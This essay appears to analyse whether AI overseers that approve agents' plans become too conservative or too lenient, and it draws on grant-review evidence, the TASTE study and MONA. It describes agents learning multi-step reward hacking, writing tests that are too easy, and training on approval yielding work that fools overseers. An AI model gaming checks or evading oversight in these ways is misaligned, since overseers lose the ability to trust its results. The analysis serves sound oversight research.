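Another problem with panels of AI reviewers is that copies of the same model share many of their mistakes. They will seldom produce the lone critic who gets a grant proposal rejected, but they may all be wrong together. Bowkis and colleagues have the same worry about combining studies that AI systems produce. Suppose ten studies each support the claim that a system is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. The chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion if their errors are independent, but 10% if they all rest on one assumption that has a 10% chance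 of being false.

People judging AI plans don't clearly benefit from discussion. Before discussion, researchers in the TASTE study agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, hardly more often than chance. They then discussed the proposals in pairs. When Baig and colleagues compared each pair's revised preferences with those of another pair, the preferences matched 49% of the time. Agreement rose only for preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence, from 59% to 68%. Discussion may have helped people see which of their judgments were sound, but the 68% comes from just 65 comparisons.

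Fear of blame could carry over to human overseers almost unchanged. If an AI agent's change breaks a company's software, people can find out who approved it, but nobody notices the improvement a refused plan would have made. An AI overseer has no career to protect, but it could learn the same caution if its developers penalized it for approving plans that failed and never checked the plans it refused. But in routine work, fear of blame doesn't seem to make people strict, since Claude Code's users accept 97% of its commands.

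### How training strengthens adaptation

A scientist learns from perhaps a few funding decisions a year and may pursue a bold idea out of conviction anyway. An agent can receive thousands of ratings, and each one pushes it toward what the overseer prefers. Suppose the overseer gives safe plans an average rating of 7.0 and equally valuable bold plans 6.9. A scientist might not notice the difference, but training that only maximizes the rating would eventually lead the agent to propose almost only safe plans. Developers often limit how far training can move a model from its starting point, which would weaken the effect.

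How training on approval changes an AI's behavior depends on what the overseer gets wrong. The shopping chatbot that Liang and colleagues trained on immediate ratings learned to make false claims, not to be cautious. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human approval removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves those they are least likely to catch. They also expect AI systems to make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might build a test of whether a model is secretly working against its developers and save it under a file name that reveals the test's purpose to the model.

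Overseers adapt as well. In a model by Liu and colleagues, x is the share of authors who write mainly to get accepted, and y is the share of reviews that rely on superficial signs of quality. Writing for acceptance benefits authors more than exploratory research does when α + βy is above zero. Superficial reviewing benefits reviewers more than careful reviewing does when γ + κx is above zero. If α and γ are −1 and β and κ are 2, both thresholds are 50%. The shares then fall toward zero if both start at 30%, and rise toward 100% if both start at 70%.

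The same rules can therefore support either outcome. A temporary reward for careful reviewing could have a lasting effect if it moved both groups past the threshold. This theoretical model of research publishing uses invented numbers instead of data, so it is evidence only that such a trap is possible.

### What approval is likely to get wrong

There are three main answers to the question of whether AI approval will be too conservative.

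AI approval may inherit the bias of grant review. In Kanke's experiment, AI judges tended to rank obvious follow-up experiments higher. The scientists surveyed by Bao and colleagues thought hypotheses close to their own were more feasible and more likely to be true, and were more willing to adopt them despite finding them less novel. Bao and colleagues then trained a model on these scientists' ratings. When two biology hypotheses differed in novelty, the model picked the one the scientist had rated higher 69% of the time. By comparison, two reviewers of the same conference papers agreed about which was better 61% of the time. A model that learns expert judgment this well may also learn the experts' preference for familiar ideas.

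Approval may instead err the other way and pass attractive but poor plans. Si and colleagues' reviewers did this when they overrated AI ideas that later disappointed. AI judges can overrate AI ideas just as easily. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026), they strongly preferred AI-written research questions to questions from real papers, while experts preferred the questions from papers.

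A judge that reads only the text can even rate an idea as more novel because its wording hides how much it draws on earlier work. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) compared researchers' own next version of an idea with an AI model's quick rewrite of the same starting point. Reading only the text, the judge called the AI version more novel in 19 of 26 pairs and the human version in 3. When the judge could check the ideas against earlier literature, those counts were 13 and 9.

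In one small trial, human reviewers were harder to impress. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues entered two AI-written proposals in the first round of selection for an Anthropic research fellowship. Nobody noticed that an AI had written them, but one ranked last and the other 37th out of 74.

An overseer will overrate the winning plan even without any bias, simply because it is the best-scored of many. Suppose an agent writes 100 plans, and the scores have a predictive validity of 0.2, close to the rough estimate for all NIH applicants given earlier. If scores follow a bell curve, the highest of 100 is about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. The plan's expected value is only

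0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5

standard deviations above the average. The plan looks like a gain of 2.5 and delivers 0.5. Choosing from 10,000 plans would raise the apparent gain to about 3.9 and the real one to about 0.8.

That is still better than picking at random, but only if the highest scores are still informative. Suppose one plan in 100 has a flaw that the overseer can't see, gets a score of 4 and is worth −1. A batch of 100 has a 63% chance of containing at least one such plan, and the overseer will then almost always choose it. On average, the overseer now loses about 0.45 instead of gaining 0.5. Asking the agent for more plans increases the loss.

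The remaining answer is that the added safety justifies the conservatism. Farquhar and colleagues describe a trade-off between an agent's ability to excel in new ways and the strength of the evidence that its actions will be beneficial. How much of that ability to give up depends on what could go wrong.

Suppose an unusual plan has an expected benefit of 10, before counting any disaster, and a safe plan is worth 3. If p is the probability of disaster and C is its cost, the unusual plan is better only if

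10 − pC > 3, or pC < 7.

If the worst outcome is a software crash with a loss of 20, the unusual plan is better as long as the chance of a crash is below 35%. If the worst outcome is a loss of 10,000, the chance must be below 0.07%. An overseer who can't follow the plan is very unlikely to be able to tell a 0.05% chance from a 0.5% chance. Refusing the plan may then be sensible, and if the overseer's best estimate of pC is above 7, refusing isn't conservatism in the sense used here.

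This argument works only if refusals prevent disasters. An overseer who stops strange but harmless plans and approves a dangerous one that looks routine loses the benefit of the harmless plans without gaining safety. Bowkis and colleagues fear something similar for AI safety research, where a convincing assessment could lead developers to release a dangerous system. An overseer can be too strict with unfamiliar plans and too lenient with polished ones, so evidence of one mistake doesn't rule out the other.

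### Is judging a plan easier than making one?

Christiano thinks checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field. Recognizing a good computer science paper is easier than writing one, and testing a computer chip is easier than building it. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a sudoku puzzle, which may take many attempts to solve but is trivial to check.

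The AI safety researcher John Wentworth disagrees. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he writes that if he closely researched almost any object in his house, he would find flaws that made his life worse but that he hadn't known to look for. Manufacturers have little reason to fix flaws that buyers don't notice. Wentworth expects the same problem when people ask AI to do alignment research (work on making AI systems act as people intend), because they won't know what to check.

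One reply was that Wentworth had attacked a different claim, since checking can be easier than making without being easy. A buyer who misses a refrigerator's flaws is still much better at choosing refrigerators than at building them. This is a fair defense of Christiano's comparison, but whether approval is safe depends on whether the overseer can check well enough for what is at stake.

Wentworth has also given an example in which making something is easier than checking it. Writing a program that eventually stops is easy, but no general method can determine whether any given program will stop. Christiano replied that an overseer doesn't need such a method, because if it isn't clear that a program will stop, the overseer can send it back and ask for a clearer one.

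This rule protects the overseer from many obscure mistakes, but it also favors legible plans, because the overseer also sends back excellent programs that they can't follow. The rule fails if a program only looks clear. Wentworth worries about an opponent who searches for work that will fool the overseer, and training on approval could produce such work without anyone intending it.

AI critics could make judging easier. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike says that people often miss bugs in code but can much more easily confirm a bug that another model has found. But to approve a plan, the overseer has to conclude that no serious flaw remains, and a critic may stop finding flaws before they are all gone. For example, in 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colors are enough for any map, and mathematicians generally accepted it for eleven years before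 one of them found the mistake.

The answer also depends on the field and on who is judging. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith doubts that such methods could help ordinary online workers evaluate new research in string theory. In the TASTE study, Claude Opus 4.6 could write detailed research proposals, but 19 models were poor at predicting which proposals experts preferred. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the experts 60% of the time, and the other 18 did no better than chance. Other researchers agreed with the experts an estimated 77% of the time. Experts' preferences don't prove that a proposal is valuable, and the test predates the leading models of late 2026.

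### When results can replace approval

An overseer doesn't have to predict whether a plan will work if the result is easy to check and failure does no harm. Mathematical counterexamples usually meet both conditions, as one found in 2026 did.

The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that use polynomials to send each point in a space to another point. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches space near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can reverse the first one. By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions.

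A computer can confirm a counterexample with exact algebra by showing that the determinant is constant and that the map sends two different points to the same place, which means no map can reverse it. Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), called the counterexample extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force. An overseer asked to approve each step of the search might have rejected some steps, but anyone can check a counterexample without judging how it was found. A failed search would have wasted little more than computing time, and a false counterexample would have failed the check.

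A quick check is useful only if it measures what people want. Software tests run quickly, but ordinary agents in the MONA experiment learned to write tests that were too easy.

| | Failure does little harm | Failure could do great harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Result is quick to check** | A mathematical counterexample: judge the result | A change to a hospital's database: try it on a copy first |
| **Result is slow or hard to check** | A new theory of history: let people test it over time | A claim that a powerful AI system is safe: judge it in advance, with great care |

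*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, suggests that alignment research may lack tasks whose results are safe to use as feedback. Researchers who want to make a model more capable can usually train it, test it and try again. Alignment researchers can't safely give an advanced system real power to find out whether it would abuse it. Bowkis and colleagues point out that these researchers must therefore rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty and experiments on weaker systems, and judge what it implies.

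### Designs borrowed from funding

A funder may pay for a pilot study before a full project, and an overseer can likewise approve an AI plan in smaller steps. Stepwise approval has the most direct evidence from AI, because MONA depends on it and Farquhar and colleagues showed that MONA can prevent multi-step reward hacking. But dividing a long plan into steps can make it less likely to be approved in full. If an overseer approves each good step 97% of the time and a single refusal ends the plan, a 50-step plan has only a 22% chance of full approval. Each step also has to be big enough for the overseer to see its purpose.

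In a contained trial, an agent carries out its plan on a copy of the system or with a small budget, and the overseer sees the result before deciding whether to go further. Si, Yang and colleagues used automatic experiments to test AI research ideas in a similar way, but they did not test whether trials make overseers more open to bold plans. Trials can also mislead overseers, and when Farquhar and colleagues based approval during training on simulated results, reward hacking returned. An agent has less opportunity to learn reward hacking if the overseer uses a trial to decide about one plan and keeps the result out of the agent's training.

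An overseer could reserve a share of the budget for plans that are harder to understand, much as funders use golden tickets and lotteries. Suppose there is room for 100 plans, and an ordinary plan is worth 3. Five places go to harder-to-understand plans, each with a 10% chance of being worth 100 and otherwise worth nothing. Together they have an expected value of 50, compared with 15 for five ordinary plans, but there is a 59% chance that all five fail.

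Reserving places for obscure plans makes sense only where failure is harmless, since an overseer can't tell whether an obscure plan hides a danger. Training also has to reward the agent for proposing such plans. Otherwise it will learn to stop proposing them, and the overseer will have nothing to put in the reserved places. The trials of golden tickets and lotteries described earlier involved grants and conference papers, so they can't show how well a reserved share would work for AI plans.

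A developer could also audit refused plans by running a sample of them. Suppose an overseer refuses 1,000 plans. The developer picks 50 at random, runs them safely and finds that 10 were worth approving. The developer would then estimate that the overseer wrongly refused about 200 plans, with a 95% interval of roughly 90 to 310. If the wrongly refused plans were mostly bold ones, the developer would have evidence of conservatism.

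Auditors need more than the agent's own report. Liu and colleagues cite a test in which auditors looking for hidden flaws in AI research were right 53.7% of the time when they had only the paper, and 81.5% when they also had records of the work. In their own model, audits that reward careful reviewing can reverse the shift toward superficial work. That result is theoretical, and Anthropic used its planted commands to test approvals, not refusals.

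An audit of refusals would also miss the plans that an agent has learned not to propose. A developer could look for those by giving the same tasks to a copy of the agent saved before the approval training and comparing the two sets of plans.
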